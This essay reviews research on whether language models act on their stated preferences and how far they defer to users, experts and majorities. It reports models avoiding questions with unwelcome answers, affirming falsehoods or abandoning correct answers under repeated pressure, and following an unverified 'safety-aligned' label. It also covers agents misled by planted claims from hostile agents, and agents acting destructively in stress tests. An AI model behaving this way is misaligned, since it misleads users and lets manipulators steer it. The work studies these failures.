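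A model's answers can depend as much on what it has read as on who is asking. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on a later card, reports that Opus 5 put the chance that it is a moral patient, a being whose interests count morally, at 41%. With access to a draft of the card and extensive internal documents, it gave between 15% and 35%. These are estimates, not preferences, and people also revise their estimates when they read new evidence. Mowshowitz suspects that the choice of documents biased the answer. To tell reasonable revision from suggestibility, a tester would have to give the model an equally long set of documents that argued the other way.

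## Do stated preferences carry over into action?

Suppose a hospital asks a language model whether it is worse to miss an illness or to treat a healthy patient, and the model's answer is that missing an illness is worse. The answer is useful only if the model then diagnoses patients accordingly. If it doesn't, persuading the model to change its answer won't change its diagnoses, and anyone who uses the answer to predict them will often be wrong.

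Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to stated preferences of this kind, where the model's answer had no consequences. Researchers have since found that such preferences show clearly in the advice models give, and that models pick some tasks far more often than others, but that the quality of their work hardly changes with their preferences.

### Advice and effort

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute measured how five models ranked 72 entities that a person might donate money to. Each model compared every pair and, separately, ranked 36 of the entities from best to worst. The two rankings had a correlation of at least 0.91 in every model.

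In fresh conversations, a user who had just won $1,000 in a lottery asked which of two entities to give it to. The models tended to recommend the one they had ranked higher, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. They also refused more often to advise when they had ranked the entities low, and three models gave different reasons for refusing depending on the ranking. When these three refused to advise on the highest-ranked quarter of entities, they almost always said the gift was a personal decision. For the lowest quarter, they gave that reason in only 51% to 61% of refusals and more often claimed they had to stay neutral. A user who saw one such refusal could not tell that the model's ranking had made it more likely.

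These correlations are weaker evidence of preference than they seem, because the two questions were so similar. Slama and colleagues measured preference by asking which entity "has the most positive impact on the world". A model that recommends the same entity to a donor has a stable opinion about which entity does good, but it may not be disposed to bring about a gift to that entity.

A harder test examined whether a model's preferences affected how accurately it answered questions. A user in a quiz promised to donate the prize to a named entity if the model answered correctly. The questions were yes/no questions about short passages, taken from the BoolQ dataset. Two of the five models were slightly more accurate when the money would go to an entity they preferred. In the clearer case, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred entities to 89.5% for the most preferred, about 64 more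 correct answers out of 9,427. One model was less accurate for entities it preferred, but the difference was significant only in the smaller of two sets of questions. The other two models showed no effect.

After the researchers stopped using prompts that discouraged refusals, the model with the clearest gain in accuracy refused more often for beneficiaries it ranked low. The model with the opposite tendency refused more often for those it ranked high. So the beneficiary's name affects some models, but entities ranked high do not reliably get better help.

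On longer tasks, which the models carried out with a command line and web search, none did significantly better for its five favourite entities than for its five least favourite. This result rules out a large effect, but each model made only 800 attempts at the cybersecurity problems, far too few to detect a difference as small as the one on BoolQ.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran a more sensitive test. They had seven models choose between outcomes in four areas: saving the lives of followers of different religions, saving the lives of people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and adopting various policy proposals. The rankings they fitted predicted about 94% of the choices they had held back for checking. They then gave the models writing tasks, presented as competition entries, and told them that a sponsor would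 fund a particular outcome if their entry won. A panel of other language models compared the entries without seeing the promised outcomes.

Across 8,400 comparisons, work done for a high-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the time (confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear advantage.

The models could write better than they had, and the judges could recognise better work, so the result was not due to a limit on either. When the prompt stressed how important it was to do well, the work won 76.8% of comparisons. Even calling the model a "world-class" essayist or translator instead of a "skilled" one raised its win rate to 61.2%.

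The models did respond to some consequences. When winning would fund something harmful, their work won only 40.5% of comparisons with work for which the prompt promised nothing. Developers probably train models to avoid harms of this sort. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are no evidence that the preferred outcomes work as incentives. That is fair for the outcomes they tested, but in three of the four areas, both the more and the less preferred outcomes saved lives. A conscientious translator might admit that she would rather save Peruvians than Danes, but she would not do worse work because the prize would save Danes. Only the fourth area, policy proposals, could include outcomes that a model would rather prevent.

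Slama and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak link between preference and performance. Training for helpfulness may override preferences when a user needs help, in which case models with less of that training could still act on them. Or the rankings may be associations that models learned from text but never adopted as goals. The drop in quality for harmful causes shows that an outcome can affect effort, at least where training has probably taught models to hold back. It doesn't show whether the subtler rankings could do the same under other conditions.

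### When models must do what they choose

Wang and colleagues tested 20 models from ten developers. Each model named the task it chose on the first line of its reply, then started on that task in the same reply.

In one experiment, models chose between a task and the same task with twice as many items. Three of the tasks were tedious (converting temperatures, sorting words alphabetically and writing Roman numerals) and three were creative (crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). A general preference for short answers would affect both kinds equally, so the researchers compared tedious and creative tasks with outputs of the same length. Models tended to pick the shorter version more often when the task was tedious. The difference was larger in more capable models, though among the nine that did not reason before answering, this trend could be due to chance.

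Another experiment used 180 real questions from Quora and 20 "leisure" questions. To make the leisure questions, the researchers told models to write about anything they liked, then had a language model invent a question that might prompt each piece. For example, it turned an essay on the hidden complexity of fungi into a casual question about what makes fungi special. Nearly every model preferred the leisure questions to all nine categories of real ones. Requests for recommendations and for ethical judgements ranked near the bottom.

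The researchers reported the strength of these preferences in Elo points, a scale borrowed from chess. If one option is *d* points above another, the chance that a model picks it is 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). The top and bottom categories were typically more than 600 points apart, so a model would choose the top one over the bottom one about 97% of the time.

A separate analysis estimated how much each feature of a question mattered with the others held constant. Questions whose honest answer the asker would probably not welcome scored 310 points lower. A model choosing between two otherwise similar questions would therefore avoid the one with the unwelcome answer about 86% of the time. Only obscenity had a stronger effect, lowering scores by 463 points. Wang and colleagues call this avoidance "covert sycophancy". Unlike open flattery, it shows only in which questions a model passes over.

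The models also ranked question categories similarly, with a median correlation of 0.79 between pairs of models. Agreement was lower, at about 0.5 to 0.6, on tasks from nine sectors of the economy, where professional and technical work ranked highest and real estate lowest. Part of the drop may be noise, because several models chose largely by position when comparing long task descriptions. Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first option by odds of 257 to 1. The analysis corrects for position bias, but a model that nearly always takes the first option gives little information about what it prefers.

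### What the choices can tell us

Economists attach real consequences to choices so that a careless or insincere answer leaves the person worse off. Wang and colleagues follow the same logic with language models and treat the work itself as the stake. A person who takes the smaller pile of filing gets home earlier, but a model gains or loses nothing obvious by choosing a shorter or longer list. The work is a stake only if the model cares which work it does, and the experiment is meant to find out whether models care in any sense that affects their behaviour.

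This experiment also barely separates stating a preference from acting on it. The model names a task and starts on it in the same reply, so the work can contradict the choice only if the model ignores its instructions. On the occupational tasks, the researchers asked the model which task it would prefer, then assigned that task and cut the work off after 300 tokens without warning. The experiment shows that models select tasks in a stable pattern, which is enough for a preference in the dispositional sense, but not that they would give anything up to get the task they prefer.

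The models may have preferred short lists because they were avoiding errors, not tedium. The tedious jobs all had right answers, while the creative ones, such as writing metaphors, did not. A list of 160 Roman numerals offers twice as many chances to make a mistake as a list of 80, so a model that had learned to avoid errors would choose the shorter list even if it didn't dislike tedium. Researchers could test between the two explanations with a job that was tedious but almost impossible to get wrong, such as copying out the same word repeatedly.

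The leisure result has a similar difficulty. The questions came from text that models had written unprompted, so the answers would be text that models were already likely to produce. A language model also wrote these questions, while people wrote the ones they were compared with. The preference may therefore be for familiar material or for a model's phrasing. A fair comparison would use the same method to turn people's essays into questions, then test whether models still preferred the questions drawn from their own text. On the dispositional view, a preference for familiar material still counts as a preference, and people have it too. But the experiment gives no evidence that models treat these questions as a rest from work, as the word "leisure" suggests.

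The result for unwelcome truths is in doubt because of how the questions were labelled. Each model rated the questions itself, and any two models gave the same rating on this feature 73% of the time. After correction for chance, agreement was 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The main analysis used each model's own ratings, so a model that avoided a question for some other reason might also have rated it awkward. The broad pattern held when the researchers used the majority rating instead, but the two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.64 across all features and differed most on obscenity and unwelcome truths.

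A model that avoids a question when offered another may also still answer it candidly when a user asks. An assistant usually receives one question and has no alternative to choose. Testing whether the tendency harms users would require giving models the avoided questions one at a time and checking whether their answers are less candid. Until someone does this, calling the tendency "sycophancy" is a guess about how the preference would affect ordinary use.

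### Principles and particular cases

*Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compares what models say about general principles with what they decide in particular cases. The researchers asked models 23 general questions, such as whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. They then gave concrete versions, such as a self-driving car that must either hit five pedestrians or swerve and hit one pedestrian, or two in another version. The probability that a model would favour a given principle differed between the general question and the concrete cases by an average of 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

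Gu and colleagues call models' decisions in concrete cases revealed preferences, the economists' term for preferences inferred from what people choose rather than from what they say. Wang and colleagues object that the cases were hypothetical and that the models had no reason to think they controlled a car. Also, different answers to a general question and its concrete version are not always inconsistent. For example, one general question is whether people put looks before money when they choose a partner. In the concrete version, the model is Peter and must choose between two women. A model could consistently believe that most people care more about looks and still have Peter choose the richer woman. Gu and colleagues' study is good evidence that small changes in a scenario alter models' answers, but it hardly tests whether models act on their stated preferences.

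Some of the measured gap also comes from forcing models to answer. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, for each of 24 models, first from the model's abstract comparisons and then from its choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When the models had to pick a side every time, the correlation between the two rankings varied widely across models. It rose markedly when they could answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the abstract questions, from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B.

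A forced answer can reflect a firm priority or almost no preference, and the data look the same either way. Letting models abstain when they state their preferences removes many of the weak answers, and the remaining ones better predict choices in the dilemmas. But when models could abstain in the dilemmas too, the correlation between stated preferences and choices fell to around zero or below for many of them. They abstained so often that few decisions were left to rank, so the low correlation does not show that their stated preferences and choices conflict. Whether allowing abstention in the dilemmas is more realistic depends on the job, because an agent halfway through a task may be able to stop and ask its user but often has to choose.

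### Costs stated and costs inferred

Medical decisions allow a more exact comparison. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave four models patients' details and asked for the probability that each patient had a particular condition. Separately, they asked the models to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision.

Let *p* be the probability of illness, *F* the loss from a false alarm, *M* the loss from a missed illness and *D* the loss from deferring. Diagnosing the illness has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*F*, ruling it out has an expected loss of *pM*, and deferring has a loss of *D*. A consistent decision-maker picks the option with the lowest expected loss. Suppose a model puts the chance of illness at 20% and diagnoses it anyway. Then 0.8*F* must be at most 0.2*M*, so the model is treating a missed illness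 as at least four times as bad as a false alarm. Yamin and colleagues used many such decisions to estimate the ratios between losses that best explained each model's behaviour. They also asked the models to state these ratios.

| Model | Decisions that fit the costs it stated for the task in general | Decisions that fit the costs it stated for particular cases | Decisions that fit the costs inferred from its choices |
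|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |

Random guessing among the three options would match a third of the decisions. The costs that GPT-5 stated with minimal reasoning matched fewer. Llama 4 Scout's stated costs for particular cases, by contrast, did almost as well as its inferred costs, mainly because the inferred costs matched the decisions poorly.

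The comparison is biased towards the inferred costs, because the researchers fitted them to the same decisions used to test them. Some models also deferred almost every time under certain conditions, which is easy to fit with a low cost of deferring. Yamin and colleagues found better evidence that the inferred costs describe something real by using them to predict how much each model's decisions would improve if it adopted a different set of costs. When they put the new costs in the prompt, the actual improvements correlated with the predicted ones at 0.56.

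### When the words change, does conduct follow?

If influence can change how a model describes itself without changing how it behaves, a persuader who relies on the description will wrongly think they have succeeded. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) reports a case of this mismatch. Models answered standard personality questionnaires and then did tasks adapted from psychology, including a card game that measures risk-taking. Post-training had made their questionnaire answers more stable and closer to human patterns, such as the tendency of conscientious people to report more self-control. But only about 24% of the links between traits and behaviour were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction that human studies suggest, compared with 50% expected by chance.

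These figures overstate the contrast with people. Human studies compare different individuals, and people who score high on extraversion really do differ from those who score low. Han and colleagues looked for the links within each model, across runs that differed in system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), randomness setting and random seed. If a model scores a little higher on extraversion in one run than in the next, the difference may be noise, so there is no reason to expect it to predict risk-taking. In the largest Qwen model, 82% of the links ran in the same direction as in people, significantly more than chance.

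Their other experiment avoids this problem by deliberately changing the self-description. Telling models to adopt an agreeable persona strongly raised their agreeableness scores, but it had no detectable effect on whether they gave in to a user's opinion about a moral dilemma, as agreeable people tend to do.

Mahajan and colleagues similarly put each model's own ranking of the 16 values into its instructions before giving it the dilemmas. This seldom brought the model's choices closer to its ranking and often moved them further away, most consistently in the Claude models.

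Yamin and colleagues had more success in their medical study. When they told models which costs to use, the decisions usually moved in the right direction, although some moved too little, too far or the wrong way. A plausible reason is that a ratio of costs bears directly on a diagnosis, whereas "be agreeable" or "privacy ranks fifth" leaves the model to work out what to do. That would also explain why telling models to try harder worked so well for Zhou and Ackerman. But a model that uses the costs it is given is following an instruction, which is poor evidence that its own preference has changed.

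Preferences can also shift when nobody is trying to change them. When Yamin and colleagues added a probability of illness to the prompt, the models deferred less and acted as if deferring had become a worse outcome, even when the probability was the model's own earlier estimate. The added probability should have affected only the models' beliefs, but it also changed how they weighed the outcomes.

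### The gap in people

People's choices also differ from the preferences they state. Gu and colleagues give the usual explanation from economics and psychology, which is that people state ideals, intentions and socially acceptable answers, but choose under constraints. The researchers expect models to show a similar gap because models learned from what people write.

Models may well state ideals for a similar reason, since post-training rewards answers that human raters approve of. But much of the gap between what people say and do comes from cost, since promising $50 to a charity is easier than handing it over. The models in these experiments gave up nothing obvious either way, so their gap needs another explanation. Gu and colleagues suggest that a concrete scenario leads the model to infer a different principle from the one it named in the abstract. The donation results fit this explanation,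 which is close to the role-play view that a statement guides conduct only within the same scene. The medical results favour the dispositional view, because the model's past choices predicted its later ones better than its account of itself did.

Few studies compare models directly with people. Wang and colleagues had no human participants, but they cite *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), which did compare the two. By their account, it found that the models' stated values were almost identical to each other, far more alike than people's, but that the models' behaviour often diverged from those values.

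The models did not work better towards outcomes they preferred, but this does not clearly set them apart from people. Professionals try to do the same job for every client, and many would still do worse work for a cause they thought harmful, as the models did. The gap between good principles and bad conduct is more worrying. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, concludes that this gap widens sharply when models act as autonomous agents. Models that do well on tests of moral judgement can act destructively when their goals conflict or when others put pressure on them. The evidence comes from stress tests in invented companies and other simulated settings, so it shows that such failures can happen, but not how common they are in ordinary use.

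## Deference to users, experts and majorities

When a model acts badly under pressure, its behaviour alone does not show why the pressure worked. Psychologists faced the same problem with people. In experiments published from 1951, Solomon Asch showed each participant a line and asked which of three others was the same length. The answer was obvious, but the seven to nine other people in the room were working for Asch, and on certain trials they all gave the same wrong answer before the participant spoke. Participants repeated the wrong answer on about 32% of those trials, according to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026). When one of Asch's helpers gave the right answer, the rate fell to about 5.5%.

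Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard proposed in 1955 that groups influence people in two ways. In informational influence, a person treats what others say as evidence because they may know something. Normative influence comes from wanting acceptance or fearing rejection, and it may lead a person to repeat the group's answer without believing it. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, add that normative influence is more likely to show when others can see what the person chooses.

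Deferring to a majority is often sensible, so seeing someone defer does not reveal which influence caused it. If *n* people agree on the answer to a yes/no question, and each is independently right with probability *r*, their agreement multiplies the odds in favour of that answer by (*r* / (1 − *r*))ⁿ. For example, a model might be 90% sure that the answer is yes, while seven independent peers, each right only 60% of the time, say no. The model's initial odds are 9 to 1 for yes. The peers multiply the odds for no by 1.5⁷, or about 17, making them nearly 2 to 1 for no, so the model should switch even if it gives no weight to anyone's approval. If six of the seven had copied the other one, the multiplier would be only 1.5, and the model should stay with yes at 6 to 1.

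To separate the two influences, researchers have to change how much approval is at stake while leaving the evidence alone, or the reverse.

### Agreeing with the user

In post-training, raters compare two answers at a time. A second model learns to predict which one they would pick, and training then favours answers with high predicted approval. When a rater cannot check a claim, the answer that matches what she already believes will often look better to her. Over many comparisons this can reward sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the cost of accuracy or candour. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gave this account early support. Soffer and colleagues recount its finding that the preference data itself favours sycophantic answers.

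Approval shapes the model in this process, but the model does not necessarily end up wanting approval. It might learn to treat what a user says as evidence, and then it should defer most where its own knowledge is weak. If it learns to please users instead, it should defer most when they are annoyed.

Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona tested whether repetition alone gets models to affirm false statements. They wrote 100 false statements, such as "All fungi are plants", and repeated each one to a model 50 times in a single conversation. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports from their paper in *Scientific Reports* that the seven models affirmed the statement in 0.08% to 12.3% of their responses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate, equal to four responses in 5,000, and GPT-3.5 had the highest. Gemini 1.5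 Pro had the second highest, at 3.1%, and the others stayed below 1.5%. All seven models are now old, and most of the range comes from the oldest, GPT-3.5.

Hearing one person repeat a claim adds no evidence, so a model that responded only to evidence would give the same answer the fiftieth time as the first. GPT-3.5 wrongly affirmed 3 of the statements the first time and 18 the last time. These errors clustered on certain statements. If every response had the same 12.3% chance of agreement, fewer than one conversation in 500 would have had no errors, yet steady rejection was the most common pattern. Weak knowledge explains a little of the clustering, since obscure statements made up 18% of the prompts and drew 23.4% of the affirmations. GPT-3.5 switched back and forth in 34 of the 100 conversations, according to Financial Express' *Why AI still gets things wrong, even when it sounds confident*.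 Someone who gives in to keep the peace would be more likely to keep agreeing. The role-play view explains the switching better, because after a page of identical claims and denials, either one is a plausible next line.

In a second experiment, the user argued with the model over 33 prompts that went from mild disagreement to insults. If models agreed in order to placate the user, they should have agreed more often as the user grew angrier. GPT-3.5 agreed with the false claim 2.6% of the time, much less often than when the user repeated it without arguing, and most of the other models also agreed less, Inc. Russia reports. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1% to 22.2%, though it was so often sarcastic that the researchers could not always tell whether it was agreeing. The comparison is rough, because the arguing user restated the false claim only occasionally, but it does not support the idea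 that models in general agree in order to placate.

A challenge that offers no argument can also be a reason to think again. *Performance of the Large Language Models* tested four systems on the Chinese national nursing examination. Each answered 237 questions and then faced three rounds of challenges. After the first round, each had changed about a third of its answers. The published counts imply that a wrong answer was two to three times as likely to change as a right one. GPT-4o changed about 55% of its wrong answers and 28% of its right ones. But all four systems ended up less accurate, because most of their original answers had been right. Gemini 2.0 Pro fell from about 86% to 73% after changing 43 right answers to wrong ones and correcting only 10.

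A model without social needs could behave this way if it treated a challenge as evidence that its answer was probably wrong. That inference is fair in ordinary use, since people mostly object to answers that look wrong to them, but it is a bad one when a tester objects to every answer.

Arguments move models further than bare assertion, at least on hard questions. Tan, Chin and colleagues found in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* that GPT-4o got only 27.32% right on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, under sustained misleading persuasion. The same model affirmed fewer than 1.5% of the plain falsehoods Rodriguez tested. Informational influence would produce this difference, because a model has less reason to trust its own answer on a hard question, and an argument gives it more reason to change that answer than a bare assertion does.

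When a model demonstrably knows better than the user, its deference is harder to explain as a response to evidence. *When helpfulness backfires* tested models with requests for illogical medical text that treated equivalent drugs as if they differed. Telling the models that they were allowed to refuse raised refusals to 31 of 50 in GPT-4o and 32 of 50 in GPT-4, while Llama hardly changed. Permission to refuse contains no facts about drugs, so it cannot have improved what the GPT models knew. It changed what they took the job to require. An employee who writes a foolish memo because the boss asked may want the boss's approval, or may simply think that writing memos is the job. Either explanation could also fit the models' compliance.

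*Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie*, from the Rochester Institute of Technology, describes a test with gentler pressure. Five models produced true and false statements about well-known films and novels, then checked them. A user then repeated some of the false statements to the models without arguing for them. In the example the researchers give in Stuff (2026), the user's message begins "For me, I really love the scene where …". Gemini and DeepSeek accepted the falsehood nearly half the time, and Claude was the most resistant. A user's fond memory is weak evidence that a scene exists, so some yielding is reasonable. But the models checked the statements in a separate conversation, so a model could call a scene invented in one conversation and discuss it warmly in another.

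Still, the problem is not rare. Bot Mutiny's *Chatbots can change correct climate answers when challenged* (2026) reports that UNESCO and University College London challenged fifteen models on climate facts, and every model eventually adopted a user's mistaken view. A single lapse per model would be enough to produce that result, though. Advice on personal matters is harder to score, since there is often no fact to get wrong. In Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, Dana Calacci of Pennsylvania State University says that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer people use a model. She also notes that changing pronouns or tone can reverse a model's moral advice. Any one measurement of sycophancy may therefore reflect more than the model's response to the user's wishes.

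### Experts, friends and other models

If models treat what others say as evidence, they should give more weight to people who are likely to know the answer. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, gave four models three kinds of yes/no questions, 300 of each. Before the model answered, the user reported that one, three, five or nine others had all given the same answer. The others were friends, "domain experts" or language models. The reported answer was right half the time, at random, so it carried no information overall, but the models saw one question at a time and could not detect this.

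| Type of question | Wrong answers with no report (range over four models) | Followed nine language models who were wrong | Followed nine experts who were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 10–12% | 16.0% | 36.5% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 4–11% | 15.5% | 39.0% |
| Moral judgement | 13–38% | 38.7% | 63.9% |

A model sometimes makes the reported mistake without any influence, and the first column of figures shows roughly how much of the other columns this accounts for. On reading comprehension, wrong reports from nine other models raised the error rate by only about five percentage points, while those from nine experts raised it by about 25. Friends had almost the same effect as other models, within two points on every type of question.

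For Llama 3.3 70B, Bajaj and Tiganj could also measure the odds that the model gave to yes and no. On reading comprehension, nine mistaken experts moved the log odds by 7.97 towards their answer, which multiplies the odds by about 2,900. If the experts were independent, this would be the right response to nine who are each right 71% of the time. The shifts for nine language models (3.70) and nine friends (2.31) correspond to accuracies of 60% and 56%. These levels of trust are modest and sensibly ordered. But the deference is less sound than this calculation suggests, because nine experts in the same field would seldom be independent, and because the prompt included the passage that contained the answer, so expertise should have counted for little.

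A desire for approval explains these results poorly. The experts were absent and would never learn what the model said. The models could at most have been seeking the approval of the user, who might be expected to care about her friends, yet they gave her friends' answers no more weight than those of other language models. When a friend and another language model disagreed, the tested models seldom changed their original answer, and 60% to 72% of the changes they did make were towards the other model's answer. When an expert replaced the friend, 81% to 95% of the changes were towards the expert's answer.

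Models show a similar pattern with documents. A study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, covered in Genetic Literacy Project's *AI regularly passes on misinformation because it relies more on the source* (2026), tested 20 models on false medical claims. Realistic discharge notes misled the models more often than social media conversations did. It is generally right to trust a hospital's notes over a stranger's post, but the models did so even when the content was plainly false. Discharge notes are also written in a different style from posts, which may explain part of the difference.

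Agreement among many messages is much weaker evidence when the messages are copies, and models seem to make little allowance for this. In *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026), language model agents arranged meetings through a shared message board, where hostile agents kept claiming that one participant was travelling all week. The researchers repeated the question in 220 cases where an agent had believed this. With the full conversation in view, the agents repeated the falsehood in 58% of responses. Removing the message that had most influenced the answer reduced this only to 50%, because the other copies supported the same belief. Removing the repeated claims reduced it to 2%. An agent has no social reason to care about someone's travel plans, so this is informational influence, but the agents weighed the information poorly. The belief also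 depended on text that was still on the board, as the role-play view would predict.

### Majorities with a group label

Soffer and colleagues rebuilt Asch's experiment for 12 openly available models of 3 to 72 billion parameters. On each trial a model first answered a multiple-choice question alone. If it was right, it saw the question again in a fresh conversation, with the answers of seven peers above it. The researchers had scripted the peers, who all gave the same wrong answer and no reasons. The questions came from nine sets, including science exams, logic puzzles and a version of Asch's lines drawn in text characters. They defined the conformity rate as

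conformity rate = (trials on which the model gave the majority's wrong answer) / (trials on which it had been right alone)

leaving out a few unreadable replies. Because the denominator includes only questions the model had already got right, the rate does not count ordinary ignorance as conformity. With unlabelled peers it averaged 13.3%, against about 32% for Asch's participants.

The researchers then assigned the model and its peers to groups. In one version, the prompt put the model in Group Blue and labelled each peer Blue or Green, and the labels had no further meaning. In another, the peers were AI assistants or humans, and in a third, they came from the model's own family or were GPT models. In a 1990 study of people, Abrams and colleagues found that conformity rose to 58% when the majority belonged to the participant's own group and fell to 8% when it belonged to another.

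The models followed a Blue majority on 16.4% of trials and a Green majority on 4.2%. The two conditions differed only in the peers' labels, so no other wording in the prompt can explain the gap. A model that only weighed evidence would ignore these labels. Averaged over all three kinds of group, the models were about twice as likely to follow their own group as the other, compared with about seven times as likely for Abrams's participants.

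| Group of the majority, which is wrong | Group of one peer who is right | Conformity, answering at once | Conformity, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | No such peer | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Model's own | No such peer | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Model's own | Model's own | 16.4% | 7.1% |
| Model's own | Other | 21.4% | 8.0% |
| Other | No such peer | 7.6% | 5.6% |
| Other | Model's own | 5.2% | 3.9% |
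| Other | Other | 8.3% | 5.3% |

The oddest results involve an ally, a single peer who gives the right answer. On a yes/no question, one dissenter among seven independent peers cancels one member of the majority and lowers the exponent in the formula from 7 to 5. Anyone who treats each peer's answer as evidence should therefore conform less when an ally is present, whoever the ally is. People do conform far less, but the models didn't. An ally from the majority's own group had no effect on them, and an ally from outside made them *more* likely to follow their own group's mistake.

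One odd label in a list of seven may make the group boundary more noticeable. That is a better guess than that the models treat an outsider's word as evidence against what the outsider says, because outsiders still influence the models weakly in their own direction. A majority of outsiders drew them to its wrong answer on 7.6% of questions they had answered correctly alone. Whatever the cause, a social psychologist who knew Asch's work would have predicted the opposite, so the strong version of the parahuman view clearly fails here. The finding may not be general, since Soffer and colleagues cite one study in which a correct ally raised conformity in most models and another in which a correct ally lowered it.

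The results of *LLMs Trust Their Own* hardly conflict with those of Bajaj and Tiganj, though its title seems to contradict their subtitle, which claims that human experts matter more than other models. Soffer and colleagues compared AI assistants with humans of no stated expertise, and the models followed the AI majority more often (17.4% against 11.8%). Bajaj and Tiganj's closest comparison was between friends and other models. They found no difference in groups and a lean towards the other model in direct disagreements. Both sets of results fit a ranking in which experts come first and lay people rank no higher than machines. Only Soffer and colleagues told the model that it was an AI, which is another difference between the experiments. Neither experiment compared human experts with AI experts, which would show whether models defer more to an expert who is human.

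Credentials had a larger effect than most group labels. Conformity rose to 19.6% when the prompt described the mistaken majority as "safety-aligned" and fell to 6.2% when it described them as not safety-aligned. A record of safe behaviour is poor evidence about a chemistry question, so this deference is less reasonable than deference to experts. It is also easy to exploit, because the credential was one unverified sentence.

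Asking the models to reason before answering halved conformity to unlabelled peers and removed most of the group effects. Soffer and colleagues suggest that the models learned a human habit from text without the motive behind it, and that such a habit is easier to override. That is plausible, but reasoning also gives a model a second way to reach the right answer, which would weaken any influence. In the persuasion experiments of Meincke and colleagues, where models had to decide whether to comply and had nothing to calculate, they gave way even with reasoning switched on.

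### A vote with no right answer

All these experiments used questions with correct answers, or at least answers that others might know better. Bito and colleagues used a question with no correct answer. Their prompt placed a model in a meeting of 20 people who had to vote on whether to display a banana or an apple. They told the model which fruit it privately preferred and that some colleagues, four in the main comparison, preferred the other. They varied one sentence, which said either that the ballot was secret or that everyone would see the model's name beside its vote.

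They ran each version 120 times and defined the conformity rate as

*r*꜀ = *N*(votes for the colleagues' fruit) / 120

They also swapped the fruits and averaged the two results, so that a liking for bananas would cancel out. They measured normative conformity as the difference between the named and secret ballots. A model without social needs would vote the same way in both, because whether the vote is public has no bearing on which fruit looks better.

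Four of the six models conformed more when the ballot was public. Five responded when the prompt added that the vote would count in their performance review, including GPT-5.1, which conformed much more under review but hardly reacted to publicity. Telling the models that they would keep working with the same colleagues also raised conformity in most of them. Bito and colleagues point out that evaluation and expected future contact strengthen conformity in people too.

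For comparison, they ran a version in which the colleagues had seen the room and noted its wall colour and lighting. Because these colleagues had relevant knowledge, a model that weighed evidence should listen to them more, and the same five models did. So most of the models responded to both evidence and exposure, and simply counting changed votes would not have distinguished the two.

The figures are less reliable than 120 independent runs would be. The researchers set three of the six models to give their most probable answer every time and allowed the two Llama models hardly any variation, so the repeated runs of each of these five models are nearly identical. In effect, they observed six models in one scene about fruit. The direction of the results is informative, but the exact rates would probably change with another question.

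Model size had opposite effects in the two studies of majorities. In the fruit vote, Llama 3.1 8B never conformed, while Llama 3.1 70B did so every time on a public ballot. In Soffer and colleagues' experiment, the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, was the most easily swayed, at 40.8% with unlabelled peers, and no other model exceeded 16.9%. Both patterns make sense if larger models know more and also read a situation more closely. Their knowledge would make them harder to sway when a question has a right answer. The fruit vote had none, so the models had only the situation to go on, and the small model may have seemed independent because it missed the point of a public ballot.

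Bito and colleagues also tested whether a speaker could gain influence. They showed the model a record of earlier meetings in which one participant had spoken first, others had agreed, and the group had adopted the proposal. Four of the six models then followed that participant's choice of fruit more than a newcomer's. This could be weakly justified, since someone whose proposals keep winning may have good judgement about shared rooms. There is only weak evidence that the influence also passed to another speaker who wore the same colour of shirt, which would be much stranger. Three models showed this effect, one showed the reverse and two never conformed. If shirt colour made no difference, at least three of the four models that conformed would still favour the speaker in the matching shirt about 31% of the time.

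Rank is different from standing of this kind. A prompt that says the speaker is a hospital's senior consultant implies that she probably knows more than the model, which is evidence for her view, and that she may judge its work, which makes her approval relevant. It also implies that the decision may be hers to make, and a junior doctor who thinks the consultant mistaken may still have good reason to defer to that authority. So a model's obedience to a superior, even when it leads to an unsafe act, does not by itself show a wish to please. An experiment would have to separate the three factors, for instance by having the consultant speak about something outside her field or by making the decision the model's own. Developers' published rules help little here because, as Soffer and colleagues observe, they cover whose instructions a model should follow but not how much weight it should give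 another agent's answer.

The public ballot is therefore the result that is hardest to explain without something like a wish for approval. The two versions of the prompt differ by one sentence of similar length, so extra words are unlikely to have caused the change. Role-play is a stronger alternative explanation. The prompt gives the model a name, colleagues and a "private preference", then says that everyone will see its vote. A model trained on a great deal of fiction can predict how a nervous committee member would act in that scene. On this reading, the wish for approval belongs to the character the model is playing.

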